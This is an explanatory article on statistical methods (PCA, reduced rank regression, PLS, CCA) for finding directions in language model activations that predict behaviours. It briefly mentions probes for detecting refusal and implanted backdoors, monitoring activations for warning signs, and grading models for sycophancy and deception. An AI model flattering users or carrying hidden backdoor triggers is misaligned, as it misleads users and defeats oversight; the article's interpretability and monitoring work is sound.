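# Supervised dimension reduction for finding behaviour-predictive directions in neural network activations

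## What is a behaviour-predictive direction, and why not just take the directions of greatest variance?

Supervised dimension reduction methods are statistical methods that condense many measurements into a few numbers, chosen for how well they predict an outcome. For a neural network, the measurements are its internal activity, and the outcome is typically something the network does. In a language model, the outcome might be how often the model flatters its user, refuses a request or gets a fact wrong. The internal activity at a single point in the model is a list of thousands of numbers. A behaviour-predictive direction is a weighted sum of those numbers that helps predict the behaviour, both on the examples used to choose the weights and on new ones.

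Researchers could use such a direction to monitor a model's internal activity for warning signs of a behaviour. They could also use it to steer the model, which means adding the direction to the activity while the model runs to change its output. Most work of this kind has used linear probes, which are linear classifiers or regressions trained on internal activity to read out a single property. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe probing as a standard tool for finding refusal and implanted backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on harmful behaviour). Supervised dimension reduction extends the idea to several behaviours at once, using one small set of directions for all of them.

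### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or word fragments) and passes them through a stack of layers, and for each token it keeps a vector of fixed length, 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama-2-7B. A layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that after layer ℓ the vector is

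h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the vector after the attention update and the formula leaves out a rescaling step. This running total is the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). If one unrolls the formula, as Barez and colleagues do, the vector at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the blocks up to that point have added. The vector at one layer, for one token or one input, is an activation.

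A direction is a vector of length one in the same space as the activations. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, which gives a single number, the activation's score. In two dimensions, the activation (3, 4) has a score of 5 on the direction (0.6, 0.8), while (4, −3) has a score of 0, though both activations have length 5.

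The linear representation hypothesis is the usual reason to expect that one number of this sort can predict flattery. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch) describes it as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions, and connects it to both measurement with probes and intervention. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) separates a weak version, in which some concepts are linear, from a strong version, in which all are, and reports that the strong version is false for some models. The weak version is enough for the methods here, which need only a linear score that predicts the outcome well enough to be useful. Whether a score does so has to be tested.

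A response of 200 tokens produces 200 activations at every layer, but the methods need one per response. Many researchers keep the activation of the last token, the only position that can draw on the whole text, since attention in these models passes information only forward. Others average over the tokens, which makes the result depend less on the final token but dilutes a behaviour that occurs in a single sentence. The choice between prompt and reply tokens also matters. An activation from the end of the prompt can be used to predict flattery before the model has written anything. An average over the reply includes activations from the flattery itself, so a direction that predicts the grade from it may reflect little more than the presence of flattering text.

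### Two tables, and three kinds of outcome

Suppose a researcher collects 500 responses from a model with 4,096 activation dimensions, and a grader scores each response for ten behaviours. The activations form a table X with 500 rows, one per response, and 4,096 columns. The grades form a table Y with the same rows and ten columns. In general, X is n by d and Y is n by q, for n responses, d activation dimensions and q outcomes.

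The first step is nearly always centring, which means subtracting each column's mean so that the numbers describe how responses differ from one another. The covariance of two centred columns is the average product of their corresponding entries, and it is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together. The covariances among all the columns of X make up the matrix Σ = XᵀX/n. With 4,096 columns, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and there are only 500 responses from which to estimate them.

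The columns of Y can hold different kinds of outcome, some of which are properties of the input. Barez and colleagues recount that early probing research tested whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be recovered from a layer's activations. Labels of this kind are easy to obtain and often close to certain. However, a successful prediction shows only that the information is present in the activation, and the model may not use it.

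Other outcomes record what the model later does, such as whether it refused or how sycophantic its answer was (how far it told users what they wanted to hear). These outcomes matter most to anyone worried about behaviour, but they are harder to measure, because a person or another model has to grade the text and the same prompt can yield different replies on different runs. They also correlate with properties of the input. If users who state an opinion receive more sycophantic answers, a direction that tracks only whether the user stated an opinion will predict sycophancy quite well.

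An outcome may also come from outside the model. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, used brain recordings from people listening to stories or watching a film. The rows of their tables are words or moments of scanning, and the columns of Y are electrodes or small volumes of brain tissue. Here a predictive direction marks information that the model's activations share with the recordings, and it need not predict what the model will do. Because such data are very noisy, Paris and Finn kept only the recording sites that the full activations predicted better than they predicted time-shifted copies of the same recordings.

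### Fitting a prediction and checking it

Least squares is the basic method of linear prediction. It picks the table of weights W, with d rows and q columns, that makes the sum of squared differences between Y and XW as small as possible. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, a tutorial for neuroscientists, give the standard solution:

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

This formula cannot be used in the running example because XᵀX has no inverse. There are 4,096 weights to find for each behaviour and only 500 responses, so infinitely many choices of W reproduce the grades exactly. An exact fit would also exist if the grades were shuffled at random. When there are more dimensions than responses, a perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the activations predict the behaviour.

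The common remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error. The solution becomes W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where I is the identity matrix, and it exists for any λ above zero. A larger λ makes the weights smaller and the fit less sensitive to the particular training data.

Two measures of how well a direction predicts behaviour recur throughout the literature. For graded outcomes, R² is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared deviations from the mean. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and values on new data can be negative. For yes-or-no outcomes such as refusal, researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen refusal has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-refusal. An AUROC of 0.5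 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Either measure is informative only on data not used in the fitting. Cross-validation provides such data without permanently setting any aside. The researcher divides the 500 responses into, say, five groups of 100, fits on four of them, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been predicted once. Cross-validation is mainly used to choose settings such as λ. But the best cross-validated score is partly due to luck, so a careful researcher also keeps held-out data, which are examples or whole behaviours used neither for fitting nor for choosing settings.

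### Why variance is a poor guide

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the obvious first method to try on X. It finds the unit vector u that maximises uᵀΣu, the variance of the responses' scores along u, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. PCA is fast and stable and needs no labels. Jeffrey Elman applied it to the hidden states of a small recurrent network in 1991. A researcher could keep the top 20 components and run least squares on those, a procedure called principal component regression, which would at least solve the shortage of data. Wu and Pillow point out that this procedure assumes the leading components of the inputs are also the most predictive of the outputs.

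PCA chooses directions u that maximise uᵀΣu, which doesn't involve Y, so the directions it ranks highest need not predict Y. Suppose activations vary along only three uncorrelated directions, which correspond to response length (variance 100), format (variance 25) and flattery (variance 1). The top two components hold 125/126 of the variance, over 99%. If the flattery grade depends only on the third direction, regressing it on those two components gives an R² of zero, while regressing it on the component that PCA ranks last gives an R² near 1. Real activations are messier, but responses do differ far more visibly in topic, length and layout than in how much they flatter.

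An experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat found something similar to the toy case. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, computed principal components from last-token activations, subtracted the top component at the twelfth layer, and let the model continue its response. The questions came from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of common-sense knowledge. Without the top component, 87% of the responses kept their meaning. 62% differed in their template, such as a stock opening like "Sure! Here is the response", 21% were rephrased in some other way, and 17% did not change. In one example, removing all of the top three components led the model to write out a rationale for each answer option. So the largest component carried mainly format, while smaller ones affected how the model reasoned towards an answer. The experiment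 used one model and mainly one data set, and it relied on keywords to sort responses into templates, but it tested the component's effect directly by removing it.

Using brain recordings, Paris and Finn compared PCA with reduced rank regression, which predicts all the outcomes through a few shared components. For each number of components, they fitted the same kind of ridge regression and scored it on the same held-out recordings, so only the choice of directions differed. With components chosen for the outcomes, prediction came within 1% of its maximum at a few tens of dimensions, on average 20 for recordings of people listening to a podcast. PCA generally needed hundreds. Because PCA did eventually reach that level, the predictive information was still present but spread over its lower-ranking components. For a researcher with 500 responses, a regression on several hundred components brings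 back the overfitting that PCA was meant to prevent.

Ridge regression also favours high-variance directions, though it does not discard the low-variance ones. Along each principal component, the ridge penalty multiplies the least-squares coefficient by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the sum of the squared scores on that component. With 500 responses and λ = 500, the length direction in the toy example keeps 99% of its coefficient and the flattery direction keeps half.

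The directions of greatest variance sometimes work well. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) reports that in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the first principal component captures most of the difference in mean activation between questions that call for reasoning and questions that call for memory. This is probably because the data consist of two sharply contrasting sets, which makes the contrast a main source of variance. A sample of ordinary conversations in which flattery varies by degrees lacks such a contrast. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) also found that correlations between model states and brain activity persist after PCA drastically reduces the number of dimensions. That result is compatible with the one from Paris and Finn, since a correlation can survive in the top components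 even when much of the achievable prediction depends on components with less variance.

Whether the directions of greatest variance predict behaviour therefore depends on the data set, and can be measured. Wu and Pillow define an input alignment index that runs from 0, when the predictive weights fall on the directions of least variance, to 1, when they fall on the directions of greatest variance. Barez and colleagues cite a benchmark in which PCA did worse than most other methods at both detecting concepts and steering, and they judge that it generally underperforms simple supervised baselines.

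Supervised methods require someone to decide in advance which behaviours to grade and then grade them, so they cannot find a behaviour that nobody thought to include. Sharkey and colleagues describe the choice as one between finding the roles of a network's components and finding components for given roles. PCA takes the first approach, so the researcher must work out afterwards what each component means. In outcome-targeted methods, the components get their meaning from the columns of Y, and any error in the grading carries over into them.

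## How does reduced rank regression choose its components?

Least squares predicts ten grades by fitting ten separate sets of weights, with or without a ridge penalty. Mukherjee and Zhu (2011) point out in *Reduced Rank Ridge Regression and Its Kernel Extensions* that it therefore ignores relationships between the outcomes. If flattery and agreement with false claims rise and fall together, two separate regressions estimate nearly the same direction twice, each from one noisy column of grades. Reduced rank regression (RRR) fits all the outcomes together, choosing the shared components that minimise the total squared error.

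Statisticians had studied regressions of this kind since the 1950s when Izenman named the method in *Reduced-rank regression for the multivariate linear model* (1975) and worked out how much its estimates vary from one large sample to another. It became popular in neuroscience after Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues applied it to recordings from two visual areas of the monkey brain, V1 and V2, in *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace* (2019). They found that fluctuations in V2 were related to only a few patterns of activity in V1, and called the space of those patterns a communication subspace. Semedo's thesis, *Inter-Area Communication in the Brain* (2018), adds that these patterns were distinct from the largest fluctuations that V1 neurons shared, so PCA on V1 alone would have put other patterns first. Wu and Pillow consider the name "communication subspace" misleading,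 because the method finds correlations, and two areas can be correlated when a third drives both.

### The objective

In the running example, with 4,096 activation dimensions and ten grades, the weight table W has 40,960 entries. RRR requires the table to be a product UVᵀ, where U has 4,096 rows, V has ten rows, and both have r columns. The number r is the rank. The method then looks for the U and V that minimise

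‖Y − XUVᵀ‖²,

where the double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared entries of a table.

Each column u of U turns an activation into one score. The component's direction is u rescaled to length one. The matching column v of V, called an outcome axis, gives the effect of that score on each of the ten grades. To predict the grades of a new response, the model computes its r scores and takes a weighted sum of them for each grade. Two responses with the same scores get the same predictions, however much their activations differ in other directions, which neuroscientists call private dimensions.

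At rank two, U and V contain 2 × (4,096 + 10) = 8,212 numbers, about a fifth of the original 40,960. The saving can be far greater when there are many outcomes. Celotto, Sooter and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations*, simulated pairs of populations that each had d dimensions. The number of samples needed grew in proportion to d for the reduced-rank fit and to d² for the unrestricted fit. The gain is smaller with ten grades, because an unrestricted regression on ten outcomes has only 10d weights.

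RRR gives a different answer from separate regressions only when there are at least two outcomes and fewer components than outcomes. With a single outcome, V is one number and UVᵀ can be any column of weights, so the rank restriction has no effect. RRR is then ordinary regression or, with a ridge penalty, ridge regression, which is a linear probe. The restriction also has no effect with several outcomes if r equals their number.

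### The algorithm and where it comes from

Products of unknowns usually call for a step-by-step numerical search, but this problem has an exact solution. Wu and Pillow give it in three steps:

1. Fit ordinary least squares, W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, and compute the fitted outcomes Ŷ = XW.
2. Run PCA on Ŷ. This means finding the top r eigenvectors of the q by q matrix ŶᵀŶ, which become the columns of V. (An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so.)
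3. Set U = WV. The final weights are UVᵀ = WVVᵀ, the least-squares weights projected onto the chosen outcome axes.

Step 2 applies PCA to the predicted grades instead of the activations. A direction in which activations vary widely has no effect on this step unless it helps to predict some grade.

The rank-one case shows why PCA is the right second step. With one component the predictions are Xuvᵀ. Doubling u and halving v leaves them unchanged, so one can fix the length of v at one. Multiplying out the squared error gives

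‖Y − Xuvᵀ‖² = ‖Y‖² − 2uᵀXᵀYv + uᵀXᵀXu.

Now hold v fixed and set the derivative with respect to u to zero. This gives XᵀXu = XᵀYv, and so

u = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀYv = Wv.

The equation describes an ordinary regression with the single outcome Yv, a blend of the ten grades in which the entries of v are the weights. Once the blend is known, finding the direction is a familiar problem. To find the blend, put this u back into the error, which becomes

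‖Y‖² − vᵀYᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀYv = ‖Y‖² − vᵀŶᵀŶv.

Only the last term depends on v, so the error is smallest when vᵀŶᵀŶv is largest. The unit vector that achieves this is the top eigenvector of ŶᵀŶ, which is the first principal component of the fitted grades. RRR therefore finds the blend of grades with the most predictable variance, among all blends whose weight vector has length one. Its first direction is the vector of regression weights that predicts this blend. Wu and Pillow derive the same result with Lagrange multipliers and prove that for higher ranks r the solution is the top r eigenvectors.

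### Two projections

Geometrically, each column of Y is a point in a space with one dimension per response, 500 in the running example. The predictions that X can produce form a flat region of that space, called the column space of X. Least squares projects each column of Y onto the nearest point in this region, so each column of the residual, Y − Ŷ, is at right angles to everything in the region.

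Because of the right angle, the error of any reduced-rank prediction splits into two parts, as in Pythagoras' theorem:

‖Y − XUVᵀ‖² = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + ‖Ŷ − XUVᵀ‖².

The first part is the error of ordinary least squares, which doesn't depend on U and V. The second part is the distance between the full set of predictions and the reduced one. RRR therefore finds the rank-r table closest to Ŷ. Keeping the top r principal components of Ŷ gives this table, by a standard result in linear algebra called the Eckart–Young theorem. This second projection takes place in the space of outcomes, where each response is a point with ten coordinates. The first projection removes whatever the activations can't predict, and the second keeps the r strongest patterns in what remains.

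Wu and Pillow warn that fitting W first and then applying the theorem to find the closest rank-r table to it generally gives a different answer from RRR. That method minimises ‖W − UVᵀ‖², whereas the second part of the RRR error is ‖X(W − UVᵀ)‖². Without the X, an error in a weight counts the same however much the activations vary along that dimension. The two answers always agree when the activations have equal variance in every direction, but the variance of language model activations differs greatly between directions.

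### An example by hand

Take three independent activation dimensions, x1, x2 and x3, with variances 100, 4 and 1, and three outcomes:

- y1 = x2 + noise of variance 4
- y2 = x2 + noise of variance 4
- y3 = 0.1·x1 + 2·x3 + noise of variance 1

One could read y1 and y2 as two graders' scores for flattery and y3 as a score for hedging. Assume for now that there are enough data to estimate everything exactly. The least-squares weights are then the true ones:

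| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The fitted outcomes are x2, x2 and 0.1·x1 + 2·x3. Their variances are 4, 4 and 0.01 × 100 + 4 × 1 = 5, which sum to 13. The noise adds 9, so the outcomes have a total variance of 22, and no linear method can achieve an overall R² above 13/22, or 0.59.

The first two fitted outcomes are identical, so their covariance is also 4. The covariance matrix of the fitted outcomes is

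| | ŷ1 | ŷ2 | ŷ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ŷ1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| ŷ2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| ŷ3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Its eigenvectors are (1, 1, 0)/√2 with eigenvalue 8, (0, 0, 1) with eigenvalue 5, and (1, −1, 0)/√2 with eigenvalue 0. The first outcome axis is therefore v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Multiplying the weight table by v gives u = (0, √2, 0), so the first direction is x2. The rank-one prediction is x2 for both y1 and y2 and zero for y3, which explains 8 of the 13 units of predictable variance. y3 has more predictable variance than either y1 or y2 alone, but one component can capture the predictable variance of both y1 and y2.

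The shortcut of truncating the weight table to rank one picks the wrong component here. It keeps the weights for y3, because their squared length is 0.01 + 4 = 4.01, while that of the shared pattern for y1 and y2 is only 2. This component explains 5 units of variance, because the large weight of 2 is on x3, a dimension that barely varies. PCA does even worse, because it picks x1, which has by far the greatest variance but can explain only 0.01 × 100 = 1.

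| Method | First direction | Explained by 1 component | by 2 | by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | x2 | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Truncated weight table | mostly x3, a little x1 | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| PCA, then regression | x1 | 1 | 9 | 13 |

RRR needs two components to explain all 13 units, and PCA needs three. Wu and Pillow's input alignment index is about 0.0025 in this example, close to its minimum of 0, so this is nearly the worst case for PCA.

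The weights in a direction are a poor guide to what makes its scores vary. RRR's second direction is proportional to (0.1, 0, 2), so the weight on x1 is only a twentieth of the weight on x3, but x1 varies so much that it supplies a fifth of the variance of the scores.

### The ridge version

When the activations have more dimensions than there are responses, step 1 fails, as plain least squares does, because many different coefficients fit the grades exactly. Picking one of these fits would not help, because Ŷ would equal Y and step 2 would become PCA of the grades themselves, so the activations would not affect the choice of outcome axes. The blog post *Reduced rank linear regression* raises this difficulty.

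The restriction to a few components is therefore not enough protection, and in practice researchers combine it with a ridge penalty. The objective becomes

‖Y − XUVᵀ‖² + λ‖UVᵀ‖².

Mukherjee and Zhu solve it with a neat device. They add d extra rows to each table: the identity matrix multiplied by √λ goes below X, and zeros go below Y. To fit the extra rows well, a regression has to keep its weights near zero, and ordinary least squares on the enlarged tables turns out to be exactly ridge regression on the original ones. The ordinary RRR algorithm therefore applies to the enlarged tables. Writing M = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY for the ridge weights, the solution is

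V = the top r eigenvectors of YᵀXM, and U = MV.

Wu and Pillow's tutorial contains an error that matters for implementation. Its main text gives V as the eigenvectors of MᵀXᵀXM, which is PCA of the ridge predictions. Its appendix instead derives V as the eigenvectors of YᵀXM, which agrees with Mukherjee and Zhu and minimises the penalised error. The two matrices differ by λMᵀM, the contribution of the extra rows.

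A heavy penalty brings back some of the preference for high variance that RRR was supposed to avoid. In the worked example with 500 responses, a penalty of λ = 500 leaves x2 as the first direction but changes the second from (0.1, 0, 2) to roughly (0.1, 0, 1), because it halves the weight on the low-variance dimension x3 and barely changes the weight on x1. As a result, x1 accounts for about half of the variance in the second component's scores, up from a fifth. With λ = 50,000, the order of the components reverses, and the first consists almost entirely of x1, the dimension PCA chose. In the limit of a very large penalty, the first component is the direction whose scores have the greatest covariance with the outcomes, as in partial least squares (PLS).

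In return, the estimates are much less noisy. Wu and Pillow simulated 50 inputs and 50 outputs linked by weights of true rank two. Each output had a noise variance of 2,500 and a predictable variance of about 100, so the inputs explained only about 4% of its variance. They repeated the experiment 50 times for each sample size and measured how far the estimated weights were from the true ones. A ridge penalty of 100, chosen by cross-validation, reduced the error substantially when samples were few. However, the simulated inputs were independent and had equal variance. Under those conditions, RRR and truncating the weight table give the same result, and there are no high-variance directions for a ridge penalty to favour.

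Mukherjee and Zhu's simulations compared eight methods with 50 inputs, 20 outcomes and 100 samples, at three levels of correlation between the inputs and with three kinds of true weights. RRR with a ridge penalty had the lowest error in every combination. Plain RRR did well when the true rank was one but was clearly worse than ridge regression alone when the true weights had full rank. This is expected, since a rank restriction helps only to the extent that the outcomes share a few components. As correlation between the inputs increased, the error of ridge regression without a rank restriction came close to that of the best method. Activation dimensions in a language model are strongly correlated, so this comparison suggests that much of the gain in prediction may come from the penalty, though the components would still be useful as a compact description.

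### Units and noise of the outcomes

RRR minimises the sum of squared errors over all outcomes, so the components it chooses depend on each outcome's units. If the grader in the worked example scored y3 on a scale twice as wide, the predictable variance of y3 would be 20 instead of 5, and RRR would choose the component for y3 first. Moving a grade from a ten-point scale to a hundred-point scale multiplies its variance by 100.

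The usual remedy is to divide each outcome by its standard deviation. In the example, y1 and y2 each have a total variance of 8, and y3 has a total variance of 6. After the division, the shared component for y1 and y2 has a predictable variance of 4/8 + 4/8 = 1, and the component for y3 has 5/6, or 0.83. The shared component still ranks first, but by a much smaller margin. On this scale, the predictable variances are easy to interpret because they add up to the sum of the R² values from the separate regressions. Standardising is still a choice, because it treats a grade that rarely varies as equal in importance to one that varies all the time.

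The choice of columns has a similar effect. The component for x2 came first only because two outcomes depended on it, and without y2 it would have come second.

Mukherjee and Zhu found this effect in a standard polyethylene production data set with 56 observations, 22 predictors and six standardised outcomes. Three of the outcomes were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.98. Plain RRR usually kept only one or two components, which predicted those three outcomes well and the others poorly. With a ridge penalty, RRR usually kept three components. It predicted the three similar outcomes less accurately but had a lower average error across all six. A set of behaviour grades with three versions of sycophancy and one of deception could cause the same imbalance.

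A second issue is that some grades are noisier than others, and two grades can share their errors, for example when the same grader model misreads a response in both. Wu and Pillow describe a version for this situation, full-covariance RRR. If Ω is the covariance matrix of the noise in the outcomes, it minimises

Tr[(Y − XUVᵀ)Ω⁻¹(Y − XUVᵀ)ᵀ],

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is the same as multiplying the outcomes by Ω^(−1/2), which gives them noise of equal variance and no correlation, running ordinary RRR, and converting the result back to the original units.

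In the worked example, the noise variances of y1, y2 and y3 are 4, 4 and 1. The shared component for y1 and y2 has a predictable variance of 8 and a noise variance of 4 along its outcome axis, a ratio of 2. The component for y3 has a ratio of 5, so the adjustment moves it to first place. If the noise in y1 and y2 has a correlation of 0.5, the shared component's ratio falls to 1.33, because two graders who make the same mistakes provide less information than two who err independently.

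Ordinary RRR gives the smallest total error in the units of the grades, and the full-covariance version gives the maximum-likelihood fit when the noise is Gaussian, so neither ordering is more correct in general.

The noise covariance Ω is unknown in practice, so Wu and Pillow start with the identity matrix, fit the weights, estimate Ω from the residuals, and repeat, typically for one to ten rounds. On simulated data with 1,000 samples, the advantage over ordinary RRR grew as they made the noise more uneven. When there are more dimensions than responses and the fit is nearly exact, the residuals are close to zero and give a poor estimate of the noise, so a researcher would have to estimate Ω from held-out predictions or repeated grading.

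Wu and Pillow stress that ordinary RRR gives the smallest squared error on the training data for any kind of noise, Gaussian or not, and the best linear approximation when the true relationship is curved. One can therefore include a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal by coding it as 0 and 1, although a method built for binary outcomes may do better.

### How many components to keep

Each added component reduces the training error or leaves it unchanged, so that error can't be used to set the rank, and researchers use cross-validation instead. Because the best rank r depends on the penalty λ, Mukherjee and Zhu choose the two together. They fit the model for every combination of λ and r on a grid and keep the pair with the lowest error on the omitted groups. In the running example, r can only be between one and ten.

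Wu and Pillow reanalysed one of Semedo and colleagues' recording sessions this way, predicting the activity of 37 V2 neurons from that of 111 V1 neurons. They tried ranks from one to ten with tenfold cross-validation. Without a ridge penalty, R² on the held-out data peaked at rank four. With a penalty of 5,000, R² was higher at every rank and kept rising up to rank seven. Full-covariance RRR also improved on plain RRR at ranks above three, but by less than the ridge penalty did.

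They conclude that the penalty recovers further dimensions that noise would otherwise hide. This is plausible, but the comparison favours ridge because they chose the penalty by its score on the same held-out data they reported, and zero was among the options. The result also comes from a single session. Still, the same neurons gave a best rank of four or seven depending on the penalty. The best rank measures how many components the available data can support with a given method, and it would probably rise with more data. A finding that "sycophancy is two-dimensional" in a language model would need the same qualification.

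Cross-validation curves are often nearly flat around their maximum, so the peak can move a good deal between splits of the data. Semedo and colleagues therefore chose the smallest rank whose performance was within one standard error of the best performance. Celotto and colleagues use the same rule with ridge RRR. In their simulations, using the rule alone, they found at least one component in 18% of the cases where inputs and outputs were unrelated. Adding a test against shuffled data reduced this to 4%.

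The number of components also depends on how researchers prepare the data. If they don't centre the columns, the means usually add one to the rank. Semedo and colleagues analysed each visual stimulus separately, and Wu and Pillow note that the rank can be low for every stimulus but high across all of them together. Similarly, a model's behaviour on coding questions might depend on two components, and its behaviour on medical questions on a different two.

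The seven components of a rank-seven model can also differ in importance. Wu and Pillow suggest reporting the participation ratio, which takes the eigenvalues of the predicted outcomes and divides the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. In the worked example it is (8 + 5)²/(64 + 25), or about 1.9, close to the 2 that two equal components would give. Eigenvalues of 12 and 1 would give about 1.2.

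### Components and the subspace they span

The objective depends on U and V only through their product UVᵀ. For any invertible r by r matrix L, replacing U with UL and V with V(L⁻¹)ᵀ gives the same predictions and the same error. At rank two, for example, one can replace the two directions with any two linearly independent mixtures of them and fit the data equally well. The data therefore determine the subspace that the directions span, but not which pair of directions within it to call the components.

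The algorithm chooses its components by convention. It requires the outcome axes to be perpendicular and the scores to be uncorrelated, and it orders the components by predictable variance. This makes the components unique, apart from their signs, as long as no two eigenvalues are equal. A different convention can give different components from the same weights. In an appendix, Wu and Pillow require the columns of U to be perpendicular instead of requiring the scores to be uncorrelated. Neither convention guarantees that the components will match separate behaviours or separate mechanisms in the network.

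Sampling error makes the problem worse when eigenvalues are close. The two components of the worked example have predictable variances of 8 and 5 and no covariance between their predicted outcomes. If a finite sample gives a spurious covariance of 1, the outcome axes rotate by about 17 degrees within their plane. With eigenvalues of 8 and 7.5, the same error would rotate them by 38 degrees, and each component would heavily mix flattery and hedging. In both cases, the plane and the rank-two predictions would not change.

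If component 2 changes when researchers repeat an analysis on new responses, they should therefore compare the subspaces before concluding that the result failed to replicate. They can safely name a single component only if its eigenvalue is well separated from the neighbouring eigenvalues.

The subspace is also uncertain when data are scarce. Each column of U = MV is the coefficient vector from a ridge regression on a weighted combination of grades. With 500 responses, that vector must be a weighted sum of the 500 training activations, so no choice of penalty or rank can recover any part of the true direction that lies outside their span.

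## How do partial least squares, canonical correlation and other supervised methods differ from it?

Partial least squares (PLS), canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and RRR all look for a direction u, which gives the responses their scores Xu, together with a blend of outcomes Yv. They differ in what they maximise. The squared covariance of the scores and the blend is a product of three factors:

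cov(Xu, Yv)² = corr(Xu, Yv)² × var(Yv) × var(Xu).

If u and v have length one, PLS maximises the whole product. CCA maximises only the squared correlation. RRR with one component maximises the squared correlation times the variance of the blend, which is the outcome variance that the scores explain. PCA maximises only var(Xu).

In the worked example, x1, x2 and x3 have variances of 100, 4 and 1. y1 and y2 depend on x2, while y3 depends weakly on x1 and strongly on x3. RRR chose x2 first, which explains 8 of the 13 units of predictable variance. The table compares x2 with the directions that CCA and PLS choose. Every direction is rescaled to length one, and each of the last three columns multiplies in one more factor.

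| Direction | Outcome blend | Squared correlation (CCA) | × variance of blend (RRR) | × variance of scores (PLS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | (y1 + y2)/√2 | 0.67 | 8 | 32 |
| (0.1, 0, 2), mostly x3 | y3 | 0.83 | 5 | 6.2 |
| (10, 0, 2), mostly x1 | y3 | 0.18 | 1.1 | 104 |

The largest number in each column belongs to a different row, so the three methods choose three different first components from the same data.

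### Principal component regression and partial least squares

Principal component regression minimises

‖Y − XU_pcaVᵀ‖²

over V alone, with the columns of U_pca fixed as the top principal components of the activations. The method has one practical advantage. Because the components don't depend on the grades, a researcher with 500 graded responses and 100,000 ungraded ones can estimate them from the full set. The cost is that any predictive direction below the cut-off is lost.

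PLS lets the outcomes influence the choice. It maximises

uᵀXᵀYv, with u and v of length one,

and the solution is the top pair of singular vectors of XᵀY, the table of covariances between activation dimensions and outcomes. In the example, this table is (up to a factor of n):

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| x2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The true weight of x1 on y3 is only 0.1, but x1's variance of 100 makes their covariance 10. The weight of x3 on y3 is 2, and their covariance is also 2. The y3 column has a length of √104, or 10.2, while the pattern that y1 and y2 share has a length of √32, or 5.7. PLS therefore picks y3 and the direction (10, 0, 2). Over 99.9% of the variance of the scores along this direction comes from x1. This first component explains 1.08 of the 13 units, hardly more than the 1 unit that PCA's first component explains. PLS then subtracts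 what the first component has explained and repeats the search. The second component is x2, which brings the total to 9.1 units.

Dividing each activation dimension by its standard deviation solves the problem in this example, and PLS then selects x2. This would only partly solve the problem in a language model, where the directions of greatest variance usually combine many dimensions, because rescaling each dimension separately does not remove the correlations between them.

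PLS remains useful because it needs no matrix inverse, so it works even with 4,096 dimensions and 500 responses, where least squares has no unique solution. RRR approaches PLS as its ridge penalty becomes very large, so the two methods can be seen as ends of one scale. When the behaviour lies along high-variance directions, favouring those directions does little harm and keeps out noise. Adding components moves PLS back towards least squares, so using fewer components acts much like a larger penalty.

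### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA maximises

corr(Xu, Yv).

As Wu and Pillow point out, it doesn't come from a regression model. It treats the two tables symmetrically, and exchanging X and Y gives the same pairs of directions. The solution comes from the singular vectors of

(YᵀY)^(−1/2) YᵀX (XᵀX)^(−1/2).

CCA is PLS on two whitened tables. Whitening a table means multiplying it by the inverse square root of its covariance matrix, which gives it equal variance in every direction and leaves its columns uncorrelated.

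In the example, the activations predict y3 with an R² of 5/6, but y1 and y2 with an R² of only 1/2 each. Averaging y1 and y2 cancels some of their independent noise and raises the R² to 2/3, still below 5/6. CCA therefore begins with (0.1, 0, 2), the regression weights for y3, and explains 5 units. Its second component is x2, which brings the total to 13.

Correlation has no units, so CCA would make the same choice if the grader scored y3 on a scale a thousand times smaller. Wu and Pillow warn that an axis can be highly correlated with the inputs and still explain very little of the outputs' variability. Suppose one column of Y records whether the response contains a stock disclaimer, which 1% of responses do. If the activations predict the disclaimer almost perfectly, CCA ranks it ahead of sycophancy, even if it accounts for very little of the total variance.

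Wu and Pillow show that CCA and RRR coincide when the outcomes are whitened. Whitening does more than divide each outcome by its standard deviation. In the example, the shared component of y1 and y2 still came first after that division, with a predictable variance of 1 against 5/6 for y3, because RRR counted two correlated grades as two outcomes. Whitening also divides the shared component's predictable variance by its total variance, which is 1.5 after standardisation. This leaves 1/1.5 = 2/3 and puts y3 first. Whitening therefore removes the extra weight that RRR gives to duplicate outcomes.

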